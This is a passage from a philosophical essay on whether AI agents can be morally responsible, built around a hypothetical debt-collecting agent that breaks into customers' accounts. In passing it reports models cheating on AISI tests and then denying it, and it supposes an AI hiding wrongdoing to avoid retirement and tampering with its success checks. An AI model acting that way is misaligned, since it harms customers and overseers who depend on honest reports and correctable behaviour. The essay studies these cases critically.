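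Gudmunsen's test also gives an odd result when no agent causes the change. Mele imagines an electrical field that alters someone as thoroughly as the brainwashers altered Beth, and he thinks this would undermine the person's autonomy too. Gudmunsen accepts that it would not, because no agent caused it. But if the field had altered Beth, the change would have been the same, and she would have had no more say in it. It is hard to believe that whether she owns her new values depends on whether the dean or the field caused the change.

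Perhaps values become one's own through later experience. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, questions what he is doing, and eventually becomes a peace activist. They doubt a robot could do anything similar.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a robot couldn't escape its original design by rewriting its own code, because it would have to judge the changes by standards that came from that design. But the mercenary also had to judge his life by some standard, and he probably got it from his parents, his comrades or a book. If starting with other people's standards prevents anyone from making values their own, it prevents humans too.

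For an AI, the more practical obstacle is that any revision of its values has to last. The debt-collecting agent might conclude during one run that collecting debts matters less than it had thought, but it would know nothing about this in the next run unless a record survived. The developer also has a good reason to prevent such revision, since an agent free to reconsider its attitude to debt collection may also reconsider its attitude to theft. A cautious developer would therefore want to withhold the freedom to revise deep values, even though that freedom might make the values the agent's own.

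If an AI can't shed the values its designers gave it, that shouldn't rule out ownership altogether. Many decent people couldn't bring themselves to torture a child and couldn't acquire a taste for it if they tried, but we still consider their decency their own. Mele's requirement that people be able to shed their values, or have arranged for themselves that they can't, seems too strict for values like these. A more plausible requirement is that an agent be able to revise some of its values in response to reasons.

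### Strong and weak design

Courtenage compares all design of machines to covert manipulation, and distinguishes two kinds. In the first, a manipulator secretly blocks all of a man's options except ways of harming someone. The man may still be responsible if he chooses one of those because he wants to. In the second, the manipulator works on the man's beliefs and desires until he can't conceive of doing anything else, so he isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks designers manipulate machines in the second way. Adding randomness wouldn't change this, because the designers also decide that the machine will act on the random result.

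People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible because they have human members, who bring values from outside the company's design and can change its rules. A machine has users and supervisors, but they are not parts of it. So an arrangement of an AI's weights, instructions and memory would lack what lets a company be responsible, even if its record were permanent. Including people in the arrangement might not help either. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that groups of humans and robots can't be morally responsible.

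Courtenage allows one possible exception. Suppose designers give a robot only a general definition of happiness and the general goal of making humans happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn the rest. The influence of its design might then be weak enough to leave room for responsibility, as the influence of teachers usually is. Courtenage doesn't say how weak that influence must be or how to measure it.

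The debt-collecting agent seems to have a weak design by this standard. Its developer built it for many kinds of tasks and may never have thought about debts, which were the firm's concern. A program that can only sort faces into categories has a much more specific purpose. But a design can be general in purpose and still control an agent's whole outlook. Bartek Chomanski, whose work Gudmunsen discusses, imagines artificial servants programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. Such a servant could spend its life deciding how best to help people but would be very unlikely to choose another career. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise describes a character more than a list of tasks.

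The strength of a design therefore depends on how much of an agent's outlook it fixes, how firmly it does so, and how specific its goal is. A developer may control more of a model's outlook than parents control of a child's, since it chooses much of the text, the examples and the corrections. But its control is far from complete. If it were complete, the question of the agent's own responsibility wouldn't arise. Still, a developer's loss of control over the result doesn't by itself make the result the agent's own. If the brainwashers had made a mistake and left Beth obsessed with stamps, her stamp collecting would be no more her own than the philosophy would have been.

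### Training an AI to accept responsibility

A developer could also train a model to accept that it is responsible for what it does, much as it trains the model to be polite. Even if the model came to believe this and didn't just say it, the belief would exist because the developer had made it a training target, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's original theory requires such a belief to be based on appropriate evidence.

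However, the cause of a belief can be different from the evidence for it. A child may learn by rote that seven eights are fifty-six and later check it by counting beans. Similarly, a model could come to believe through training that it is responsible for its actions, and later find good evidence that it is. So the fact that the developer wanted the model to hold this belief doesn't show that the model lacks evidence for it.

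A better test is whether an AI's belief about its responsibility would change if the evidence did. A developer could train one copy of a model to accept responsibility and another to call itself a mere tool, then show both the same records of their behavior and responses to reasons. If neither belief changed, the best explanation of what each copy believed would be what it was trained to say. The developer could also show the first copy a log in which an outsider had secretly written one of its steps. If its belief rested on evidence, it should disown that step and continue to own the others.

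Tests like these would mostly show whether the model was tracking its own part in events. It is harder to tell whether the model has good evidence that blaming it would be fair, because training might distort its arguments as well as its conclusion. A model trained to accept blame might be as inventive in finding reasons why it deserved some as Mythos 5 was in arguing that its victim was simulated. The model would then seem thoughtful and sincere, but its maker would have engaged in responsibility laundering by training it, before anyone was harmed, to accept blame that the maker wanted to avoid.

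An honest developer could instead build a model that really did respond to moral reasons, show it accurate records of its doing so, include the arguments against its being responsible, and let it reach its own view. The developer might still hope for a particular answer, as the small boy's father does when he turns him round to look at his crying sister. But the model's belief would rest on evidence, and Fischer would have little reason to reject it just because the developer had planned it. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer favours a positive condition on an agent's history, beyond the absence of manipulation. If that condition is taking responsibility, a belief the model reached by examining its own conduct might count, but one that was in place from the first moment presumably wouldn't.

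Fischer has considered dropping the theory's requirement that agents believe people could fairly resent them for what they do. Without that requirement, holding this belief would not help a model count as owning its actions, so training it to accept blame would matter much less.

### Who is left to answer for the break-in

If design always defeats ownership, no improvement in AI will produce a machine that can fill the responsibility gap. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that such a machine couldn't fill even part of it, because robots that can't be moral agents can't be partially responsible either. The firm then couldn't blame its agent for the break-in, but the developer wouldn't be culpable for it either. The dean is to blame for Beth's new life because he set out to override her values, and a developer that took every reasonable precaution did nothing comparable. The agent would stay permanently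 in the middle region where Sparrow puts child soldiers, and the customers would still have no one to blame.

If design doesn't defeat ownership, an AI with the right capacities might be to blame for the break-in. The developer would still have to be judged on its aims, its testing and whether it should have foreseen what a model with those dispositions might do. Fischer's argument that Ernie is responsible doesn't excuse Diana. If the event she wanted was a murder, she would still be to blame for planning it over thirty years, even though Ernie, whom she created to commit it, decided to do so after careful thought.

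## What holding an AI responsible could and could not do

Suppose the debt-collecting agent meets every condition for responsibility, so that the customers can fairly blame it for taking their money. They might still get less from holding it responsible than from holding a human debt collector responsible. They want someone to explain the break-in and admit that it was wrong. They want to direct their anger at whoever deserves it, and some want punishment. They also want their money back and some assurance that this won't happen again. An AI could provide some of these without being responsible, and might be unable to provide others even if it were.

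| What the customers want | What the AI would need | Whether anyone else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | An accurate account of its own reasons | Engineers could work out much of it from the records |
| An admission of wrong | An understanding of why the act was wrong, and perhaps remorse that it feels | The firm could admit only its own part |
| Blame that reaches its target | The ability to understand blame and change because of it | No, if only the AI is to blame |
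| Punishment | Either the capacity to suffer or goals that people can frustrate (philosophers disagree) | No, if everyone else took proper care |
| Repair | Money, and permission to return it | The firm could pay |
| Prevention | A lasting change in its values or its access | The firm and the developer could restrict or replace it |

### Explaining the wrong and admitting it

Sparrow thinks that when soldiers die in war, their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what reasons that person had. The customers could put the same questions to the agent. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) doubt that current systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain or justify their decisions. Agents that write out their reasoning as they work now leave more evidence, though nobody can be sure that the written reasoning is what led to their decisions.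 Engineers could work out much of what happened from the log whether or not the agent was responsible, but only the agent could try to justify its choice or admit that it had no justification.

An admission of fault may not be enough if the agent feels nothing. Semler discusses a company whose structure leads to an oil spill for which no individual is to blame. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, in that it can believe it is at fault, make amends and correct whatever led to the offence. Semler agrees, and thinks an unconscious AI could do the same and sincerely wish that it had acted differently. However, people sometimes want a wrongdoer to feel bad about what happened, which neither the company nor the AI could do.

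How much this matters depends on the harm. A customer whose rent payment bounced may be satisfied with a refund, a letter to the landlord and a frank admission. But a lorry driver who kills a child would owe the parents more than an accurate account of the accident.

### Blame that gets through

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that a robot that works among people has to learn from their criticism, because no programmer can write rules for every situation. It therefore needs "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an act as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that leads the robot to judge similar acts differently in future. This state doesn't have to hurt. On Cogley's account, people blame a wrongdoer to mark her act as wrong and to tell her so, in the hope that she will acknowledge it. Cogley concludes that a robot would deserve blame if it had acted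 wrongly, could acknowledge this and could tell people that it was changing.

A spam filter also changes when users correct it, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for losing an invitation. Cogley's robots differ because they are sensitive to moral considerations in their own work, so the argument depends more on that sensitivity than on machine guilt. If the debt-collecting agent lacked that sensitivity, the customers' complaints would only be data that made another break-in less likely.

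Altehenger and Menges point out that blame can serve many of its purposes without reaching its target. People condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and so work out together what they should never do themselves. Pedestrians who blame a self-driving car for putting speed before their safety are standing up for themselves and showing other people which rules they care about. Altehenger and Menges conclude that there is some reason to blame AI systems even if the systems aren't blameworthy, since blame probably wouldn't harm them. But if so, an AI's responsibility adds less than it seemed to, because the customers could protest just as well against an agent that didn't own its actions.

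Altehenger and Menges also suggest that blame might change an AI's behaviour more reliably than a person's, because a well-programmed AI wouldn't give in to temptation after learning its lesson or respond to criticism by blaming somebody else. This looks optimistic so far, given Mythos 5's attacks and the denials from models that had cheated in AISI's tests.

### Whether punishment has to hurt

Sparrow's objection to holding machines responsible rests on the view that to call someone responsible for a wrong is to say that others could appropriately blame her, and therefore punish her. On this view, a machine can be responsible only if it is possible to imagine punishing it. An army could dock a robot's wages, if it earned any, or confine it, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow accepts that this might satisfy a desire for revenge, but thinks it would be punishment only if the robot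 suffered.

The suffering would also have to move people. Sparrow imagines a grieving relative asking whether the robot has suffered enough. It would not be enough to answer that its gears need oil, or that it can't go online to play chess. Sparrow also proposes a test. If the army had really punished one aircraft and it then turned out that a different one had dropped the bomb, people would feel that they had seriously wronged the first and owed it something in return.

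A machine that passed this test would be what Sparrow calls a moral person, and people would have to care about its death as they care about a soldier's. But armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers, so they would have no reason to replace a soldier with a machine that can suffer in the way responsibility requires.

The second half of this dilemma is weaker outside war. The firm didn't buy its agent to spare clerks from danger, so it could still prefer the agent for its speed and low cost. It would then have to ask what it owed a moral person that chased invoices day and night without pay. Even in war, sparing soldiers isn't the only reason to use robots. Zając's *Punishing Robots* mentions that robots might aim more precisely and kill fewer civilians.

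The first half assumes that a being can be responsible only if it can be punished. On the "ledger" view, which ties responsibility to moral judgments and not to feelings, an emotionless being like Spock could be responsible even if nothing anyone did to him would make him suffer. If that view is right, Sparrow's argument shows only that punishment, one particularly harsh response to wrongdoing, might be unavailable.

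### Punishing a machine that feels nothing

Zając answers Sparrow by separating four purposes of punishment. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and retraining it is a form of rehabilitation. Deterrence works by threatening to frustrate the robot's goals, and the frustration doesn't have to feel bad. Only retribution, making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, needs a robot that can suffer.

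Zając illustrates deterrence with orders to clear a house of armed enemies. A robot ordered not to kill anyone unarmed would fail its mission by doing so. This deters it completely, provided it understands the order and has no other purpose. If the limit is three unarmed deaths, the robot has a reason to avoid even the first, because each death leaves it less freedom later. But it may no longer have this reason in the last room. If the house has four rooms with three civilians in each, and the robot clears the first three rooms without killing any of them, it could throw grenades into the last room and stay within the limit. A third order sets no fixed limit, but if the robot kills anyone unarmed, there is a 90% chance that its commanders will declare the mission a failure. It would then kill an unarmed person only if it thought that holding back would leave less than a 10% chance of success.

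The firm could give its agent a similar order about customers' accounts. The agent would stay out of them unless it thought honest methods had less than a one in ten chance of recovering the money. For customers who have no intention of paying, the chance might well be that low. A flat prohibition would be safer, at least if the agent obeyed it. The 90% rule also lets a large enough gain justify burglary, and an agent that stays out only because the gain is too small hasn't understood what is wrong with breaking in.

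Marc Champagne, who proposed with Tonkens that officers volunteer for blame, denies that unfeeling robots can be deterred at all. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, he compares them to sociopaths, who may behave well most of the time but don't care whether others blame them. Zając seems right that a robot with a goal has a reason to avoid whatever would hinder that goal. But the comparison is still partly persuasive, because most people wouldn't trust a sociopath with their bank details just because he had something to lose by stealing.

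Cogley accepts that punishment may, by definition, have to harm someone, and uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. If people hurt human offenders because the pain of guilt teaches them to behave better, offenders who could learn without pain would be an improvement. If people hurt offenders because they enjoy it, that is a reason to doubt human punishment, not to worry about robots. This argument omits retributivists who take no pleasure in suffering but think wrongdoers deserve it. Zając answers that other things often matter more than retribution. After the Second World War, the Allies gave Emperor Hirohito immunity to help secure the peace. This example shows that retribution can be outweighed, but not that it has no value.

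Cogley also admits that engineers might build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Punishing such a robot would teach it nothing more. Cogley thinks the punishment could still show the enemy that the army took their deaths seriously. But if the army destroyed an expensive aircraft to show this, the enemy might be impressed mainly by how much money the army had lost.

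Another objection is that retraining an AI is repair, like fixing a car's brakes, and not punishment. People who treat an AI this way take Strawson's objective attitude towards it, which would be an odd way to hold it responsible. Reforming a human offender is different, because a prison course gives him reasons that he can reject, whereas changing an AI's weights need not give it any. Cogley's robot is closer to the offender on the course, because it changes in response to criticism that it understands.

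Repair could also undermine ownership, as brainwashing did in Beth's case. The retrained agent might leave every account alone without its restraint being its own. The customers would be safer, and most firms would probably accept that result, but nobody would have persuaded the wrongdoer that it had done wrong.

### Wanting a culprit

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that when robots cause harm, people will still want to punish someone even if no one deserves it. He calls this mismatch the "retribution gap". People in every known society punish those who break shared rules, and in experiments they do so even at a cost to themselves. Many say they favour deterrence, but the punishments they choose depend mostly on how much blame they think the offender deserves. Robots will cause more harm as they do more work, yet Danaher doubts that they have the mental capacities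 needed to deserve blame, and he thinks their makers will often have too little influence over what the robots do to deserve it either.

A strict retributivist could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but thinks an unsatisfied desire to punish could still do damage. It could lead people to punish someone who isn't to blame. The trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita is one warning. The Americans executed the Japanese general for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. People might also lose trust in courts that can't find anyone guilty, and some might turn to vigilantism. Danaher adds that opponents of retribution could see an opportunity, since harm without culprits might make other approaches to punishment more attractive.

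If the debt-collecting agent really were responsible, it would be a fitting target for blame, but people might still not be satisfied. Danaher observes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer and wasn't content with fines for their banks. Similarly, if the AI deserved blame but couldn't suffer, customers might still want to punish someone at the firm, even if they knew the AI had robbed them.

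People might take out their anger on robots, much as the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher warns that a company could avoid blame by designing its robots to attract this anger. If the robots weren't responsible, that would be responsibility laundering.

### What would bear the sanction

A court can imprison a burglar because there is only one of him and he still exists when the sentence begins. The run that entered the customers' accounts may have ended before any customer noticed. The firm could erase the agent's record of the work, but that would destroy its information about the offence and some of the evidence. The developer could retire the weights, but that would also end thousands of other runs, most of which had stolen nothing. Developers also retire old models when they have better ones, so retirement might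 be hard to recognise as a punishment.

Copies make it harder to give an AI the punishment it deserves. A copy that the developer saved before the break-in would have the same character as the agent but wouldn't have done anything, so it would no more deserve punishment than a burglar's twin would. If the firm copied the agent and its record afterwards, both agents would seem to remember the crime. Punishing both might double the penalty, but punishing only one would spare another with the same connection to the act. No one can give a prisoner back his years in prison, but a developer with a backup could restore an agent that had been destroyed.

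The firm can act to prevent harm without settling which copy is guilty. If a copy is likely to enter accounts, the firm has reason to restrict it, whatever it has done. Altehenger and Menges take an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which officials revoke a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident. The company's staff may change, but the company still can't run ferries. The firm could likewise take bank access away from every copy of its agent. Copying can even help, because one successful correction to the model can protect the customers of every firm that uses it.

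It is less clear that punishing one AI would deter others. Samir Chopra and Lawrence White, quoted in Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), think it could teach other artificial agents a lesson if those agents were intelligent enough, as companies learn when a court punishes one of them. But an AI would have to care what happened to it, and a run that expects to finish within the hour may have no reason to care what happens to the model next month. Zając's method avoids this problem by threatening the goal the run is pursuing at the time.

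Like a human criminal, an AI that did care about its own retirement would have a reason to hide what it had done, and it might learn to do so. Zając concedes that a robot might tamper with whatever determines whether its mission has succeeded, but doesn't expect this to be a serious danger in the robots under discussion. The cheating that AISI found suggests that such tampering is already a danger.

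Semler would let people ignore most questions about which copy deserves what. Semler assumes that an AI that isn't conscious has no welfare or rights, so nothing people do can wrong it. On that assumption, they may destroy it, reprogram it repeatedly, punish it in advance or punish it for something it didn't do, whichever works best. This makes sanctions much simpler but unrelated to what the AI deserves. By Sparrow's test they aren't punishment, since people would owe nothing to an innocent machine they had sanctioned. Some philosophers deny that moral status requires consciousness. If they are right, destroying a model to punish one of its runs could be a serious wrong.

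Abbott and Sarch (2019) conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because it might be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Those objections would still apply if the AI were responsible. The customers would gain little from a trial of the agent if better access controls would protect them.

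### Jobs for an agent that feels nothing

Even if an AI is responsible, it may not be suitable for every job a responsible person can do. Semler compares a mechanic deciding whether to move a customer up the queue because she needs to get home to her sick cat with a military commander deciding whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her. Semler holds skill and moral competence constant, and assumes that the AI is responsible but not conscious. It then shouldn't matter whether the mechanic is an AI, because the customer only needs someone to repair her car and consider her request fairly. But the soldier needs a commander who shares her unit's feeling of being in it together, and who will have to live with the decision if she dies.

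Semler would also keep such AIs off juries. They might be less biased than people, but a defendant is supposed to face a jury of peers. Semler draws on an argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that some decisions should be made by those who could one day be subject to them. An unconscious AI will never be a defendant who fears prison. In medicine, an AI might be adequate for a single screening, while a patient in long treatment may want a doctor who feels how serious it is.

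One difficulty is that humans don't always have these feelings either. A commander numbed by years of war can still be a good commander, and courts don't dismiss jurors for feeling little sympathy. Semler could answer that people hope for more from such commanders and jurors and can fairly criticise them for not caring, whereas an AI that can't feel has no such failing to correct.

Sending reminders is more like repairing cars than commanding soldiers, so Semler's argument wouldn't rule out the firm using an AI to collect debts. Semler does advise against using one where people would need to blame it retributively if things went wrong. But no one at the firm expected a routine office job to end in burglary, so the advice is hard to follow without limiting what the agent can do.

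### Whether anyone should build one

Perhaps people shouldn't create responsible machines at all. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) argues that a machine without capacities much like ours can't be responsible, so no army should let it decide whom to kill. With those capacities, it would be able to value things, care about others and suffer, and it would be cruel to make it only to send it to war. A human soldier may be supporting a family or saving to start a business, while the machine would have been created only to fight. It might also be afraid, get bored or want to run away, so the army would lose some of the advantages it had hoped for.

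Zárdai assumes that a machine with all the other capacities for responsibility would also be conscious. If Semler is right that responsibility doesn't require consciousness, an army or a firm could avoid the cruelty by building responsible machines that feel nothing. Champagne would object to these machines too. Societies have to live with human sociopaths because nobody controls who is born, but no one has to manufacture unfeeling agents that make their own decisions. In the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, the detective throws away a revolver whose bullets are little cowboys that choose where to go. Champagne compares unfeeling agents to that revolver and thinks that clever machines without this kind of autonomy would meet most needs.

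Cogley is more worried about machines that have to make moral decisions but are insensitive to moral reasons. An army that sends a robot among civilians should want one that can recognise innocent people and treat their innocence as a strong reason not to attack. Similarly, a firm that gives an agent its customers' personal details and lets it find its own ways of recovering money should want one that can see why some of those ways would wrong the customers. An agent that can only send reminders from a list hardly needs moral understanding. The ability to see such wrongs is one of the main capacities that would make the agent responsible, and the firm would have good reason to want it even if nobody ever held the agent responsible.

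## Whether an AI's responsibility leaves less for people

A firm might also want a responsible agent for a worse reason, so that it could blame the agent when something went wrong. This responsibility laundering would distract people from the blame the firm deserves, but would reduce that blame only if one of two ideas were true. One is that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for any harm, so whatever the agent takes on reduces somebody else's share. The other is that a later agent's free choice relieves everyone who acted earlier of responsibility.

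### Whether there is a fixed amount to share

Michael Zimmerman argued against the first idea in 1985, denying that a person's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the mistake of treating responsibility like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. In his view, a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about her, the outcome and the connection between them, such as how much her action contributed and what she could foresee.

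Suppose an assassin shoots and kills someone. In a second version, another assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. The first assassin has done the same thing as before, so it would be strange if he were now only half as responsible. In a third version, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. Kaiserman thinks that each assassin is then less responsible than a lone killer, because his shot was only part of what caused the death. Zimmerman disagrees because even a lone killer's success depends on circumstances, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest.

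Even if Kaiserman is right about the hardy victim, it makes no difference that the second assassin was a responsible agent. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself, the first assassin's shot would still have been only part of the cause. In the bank-account case, we can likewise replace the agent with a program that does not own its actions but makes the same transfers when given the same files and instruction. If the firm took the same risk with the same information, it deserves as much blame for deploying the agent as it would for deploying the program.

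Compensation differs from blame. On the usual view, the payments to a customer should add up to her loss, so the more one party pays, the less the others have to. This may be one reason people are tempted to think blame works the same way.

Kaiserman does find a trade-off in cases of manipulation. Suppose a woman wants someone dead. She sends a trolley towards ten people, knowing that a man at the switch will save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill her target. The man acts for a good reason, and Kaiserman thinks that both of them are responsible for the death, although the man may deserve praise for saving the ten. If she hypnotised him into diverting the trolley, he would not be responsible at all. If he acted partly because of the hypnosis and partly for his own reasons, then the more the hypnosis influenced him, the less he was responding to reasons. Similarly, the harder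 a developer's training pushed an agent towards theft, the less the theft would be the agent's own. But the developer's responsibility would not depend on the agent having less. A developer that planned the theft would be to blame even if the agent chose it freely, just as Diana is to blame if she designs Ernie to commit a murder.

### When someone else's choice comes in between

Sparrow defends the idea that a later choice cuts off earlier responsibility, writing that an autonomous agent's authorship "serves to block the attribution of responsibility for those actions to others". In the same note, however, he allows that others can share responsibility for the outcome, for example by helping the agent or creating the circumstances in which it acts. This removes most of the protection a firm might want, because the firm can be responsible for the customers losing their money even if the choice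 to rob them was entirely the agent's.

People often make such judgments. A man who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer was sane and acted freely. A bank manager who gives the vault keys to a clerk with a record of theft shares the blame when the clerk steals again. To return to Sparrow's comparison, even the father of an adult son would be seriously at fault if he left a loaded gun where his son would find it when enraged. He would be to blame for his own act, whereas under vicarious liability, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes it, the law can make parents liable for what their young children did.

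Sparrow gives two reasons for holding whoever orders the use of a weapon of mass destruction responsible for all the deaths. One is that this person should expect non-combatants to die. The same would apply to a commander who sent out an autonomous aircraft expecting it to bomb prisoners, however freely the aircraft chose to do so. The other is that nobody else could plausibly be responsible. This is a reason only if the commander would have been less responsible had there been another candidate, which is the point in dispute.

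Lawyers have a related idea, the intervening act, which is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility for a harm. In one of Kaiserman's examples, a man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. Another of the victim's enemies happens to walk past and relights it. The first man seems less responsible for the death than if his own flame had reached the bomb. His responsibility would seem equally reduced if lightning had relit the fuse, so the second enemy's responsibility can't explain the reduction. Kaiserman argues that the first man is less responsible because lighting the fuse turned out not to be enough to cause the death. He is hardly less to blame for trying to kill someone.

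Criminal law gives free choices more weight. In a philosophical example adapted from the television series *The Wire*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. He thinks Omar will probably take revenge, and Omar does. In Anglo-American criminal law, Omar's free and intentional act breaks the connection between Stringer's act and the death. Stringer would therefore probably escape conviction for the death, though few people would think him morally innocent.

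Zimmerman suggests that other people's choices often reduce our responsibility because we find them hard to foresee and control. If so, someone else's choice is a poor excuse when it was foreseeable. A decorator who goes out for wallpaper and leaves his client's front door unlocked can't put all the blame on the burglar who walks in, since people lock doors to keep burglars out. Likewise, a firm that buys an agent because it can find its own ways of recovering money should expect the agent to find some that nobody would have approved. If the firm couldn't have foreseen anything like what the agent did, it has a partial excuse, but it would have the same excuse if the cause had been an obscure bug.

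The firm could give a better argument, which is that people may trust responsible agents to behave well and need to take precautions only against others. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to an adult may assume that she won't stab anyone with it, but he can't assume this about a toddler. If that is right, the agent's status would lower the standard of care the firm had to meet. But the shopkeeper's trust is reasonable because nearly all adults who buy kitchen knives use them for cooking, and the law deters many of the others. An agent can be capable of acting responsibly without having a record of doing so. Employers check the references of applicants who would handle customers' money, even though they know the applicants are responsible adults.

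### Companies and their members

People already hold companies, which are artificial agents, responsible alongside human beings. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, after setting sail with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An inquiry found failings in the ferry's design and in the company's monitoring and safety procedures. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but a judge threw out the cases. The prosecution had to show that the danger was obvious to them, but communication within the company was so bad that nobody could prove the defendants had heard about earlier sailings with the doors open.

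Philip Pettit uses this disaster to argue that we should hold companies responsible. Otherwise a company may do something terrible while none of its members deserves much blame, and people could deliberately organise themselves to make this happen. Pettit and Christian List think that holding the group responsible makes up the shortfall, but they don't mean this to excuse members who were at fault.

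In practice, holding a company responsible may still let its members off, if everyone loses interest once it has paid a fine. Some philosophers would prevent this by distributing the group's responsibility among its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, critics object that collective responsibility is unfair to individuals. It could also be too lenient, if a member's share of the group's responsibility replaced her own. Kaiserman imagines a terrorist who kills someone to further his organisation's aims, and another who does the same without knowing that the organisation has just expelled him. If shares replaced individual responsibility, the first might be less responsible than the second because he was still a member, which is hard to believe.

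Kaiserman also doubts that companies often do harm for which no individual is responsible. Even if no one at the ferry company could have foreseen the disaster on the day, some people could have fixed the company's communications earlier. Tracing the break-in back in the same way would lead to whoever decided which actions the agent could take without anyone checking them.

A responsible AI could make up a shortfall in blame much as a company does, but it would help less with Pettit's worry about people who organise themselves to avoid blame. A fine gives a company's owners a reason to improve it, but blaming an AI agent doesn't hurt the firm that uses it unless people blame the firm too. A firm that could keep the blame on its agents would therefore have a reason to give them the decisions most likely to end badly.

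### Measuring how much depended on each party

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on what that party did. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any of the winning voters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could matter, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

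In the bank-account case, the customers would have kept their money if the developer hadn't released the agent, if the firm hadn't deployed it, or if the agent had decided to stay out. For each of these, *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. The total is 3, so there is no fixed quantity to divide. Nor does the calculation depend on whether the agent counts as responsible. If a faulty program had made the same transfers, the fault would have a degree of 1, and so would the release and the deployment. (So would the customers' late payment, which shows how little a high score has to do with blame.)

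The degrees change when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a customer has $1,000 in her account, her rent is $900, and the firm runs two agents that each take $200 from her. Either transfer alone would have made the rent payment bounce. One agent's holding back would have made a difference only if the other had also held back, so *k* is 1 and each agent has a degree of 1/2. With ten such agents, each would have a degree of 1/10. But the rent would have gone through without the firm's decision to deploy them all, so that decision has a degree of 1 however many agents the firm runs.

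Kaiserman thinks this measure gets the two assassin cases the wrong way round, because it gives each assassin 1/2 when either bullet would have killed the victim and 1 when both were needed. He accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy, and it does seem wrong that a second killer should halve the first one's responsibility. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, likewise considers both assassins clearly responsible when neither could have prevented the death. But neither Kaiserman's view nor the measure he attacks gives the firm what it wants, because on both it makes no difference whether the other cause was a responsible agent.

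The results also depend on how one describes the case. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A simple description makes both throws causes, with a degree of 1/2 each. If the description includes which rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause, and Suzy's has a degree of 1. Her degree falls back to 1/2 if we refuse to consider that Billy, who never misses, might have missed. A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), takes account of what is normal, because this affects what people call a cause. If this helps a firm whose agent did something very unusual, it would also help a firm whose program robbed customers because of a bug, since that would be unusual too.

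### What each party believed

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to have, given what it believed before it acted. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each situation the party thought possible by the party's degree of responsibility in that situation, then add up the results.

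Suppose the developer thought there was a 5% chance that its agent would break into someone's account. The release's degree of responsibility would be 1 if the agent did so and 0 if it didn't, since there would be no break-in to be responsible for. The developer's degree of blame is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If the developer had put the chance at 40%, its degree of blame would be 0.40.

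The agent knew that the transfers would take the customers' money, so its own figure would be close to 1. The developer's figure depends on what the developer believed about the risk, so it would still be 0.05 if the agent were only a program and couldn't be to blame for anything. The figures therefore don't divide the blame, with about 95% going to the agent and 5% to the developer.

The agent's moral abilities could indirectly reduce the developer's blame if they gave the developer good reason to lower its estimate of the risk from 40% to 5%. But a much simpler program with an equally good safety record would justify lowering the estimate just as much.

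If blame depends only on what a developer believed, the developer can lower its blame by not testing its agent. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, his degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. But a lawyer could argue that he should have read the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and his blame is high given what he would then have believed. Similarly, if ordinary tests would have shown the developer a 40% risk, then 0.40 is the fairer figure for its blame, whatever it actually believed. Using what people believe after the event would often be too harsh, since almost any disaster looks more likely once it has happened.

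Degrees of blame and responsibility can differ widely, as they do in a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If ten firms deployed identical agents, expecting that one of the ten would rob its customers, they would all have the same degree of blame, including the nine whose agents robbed no one.

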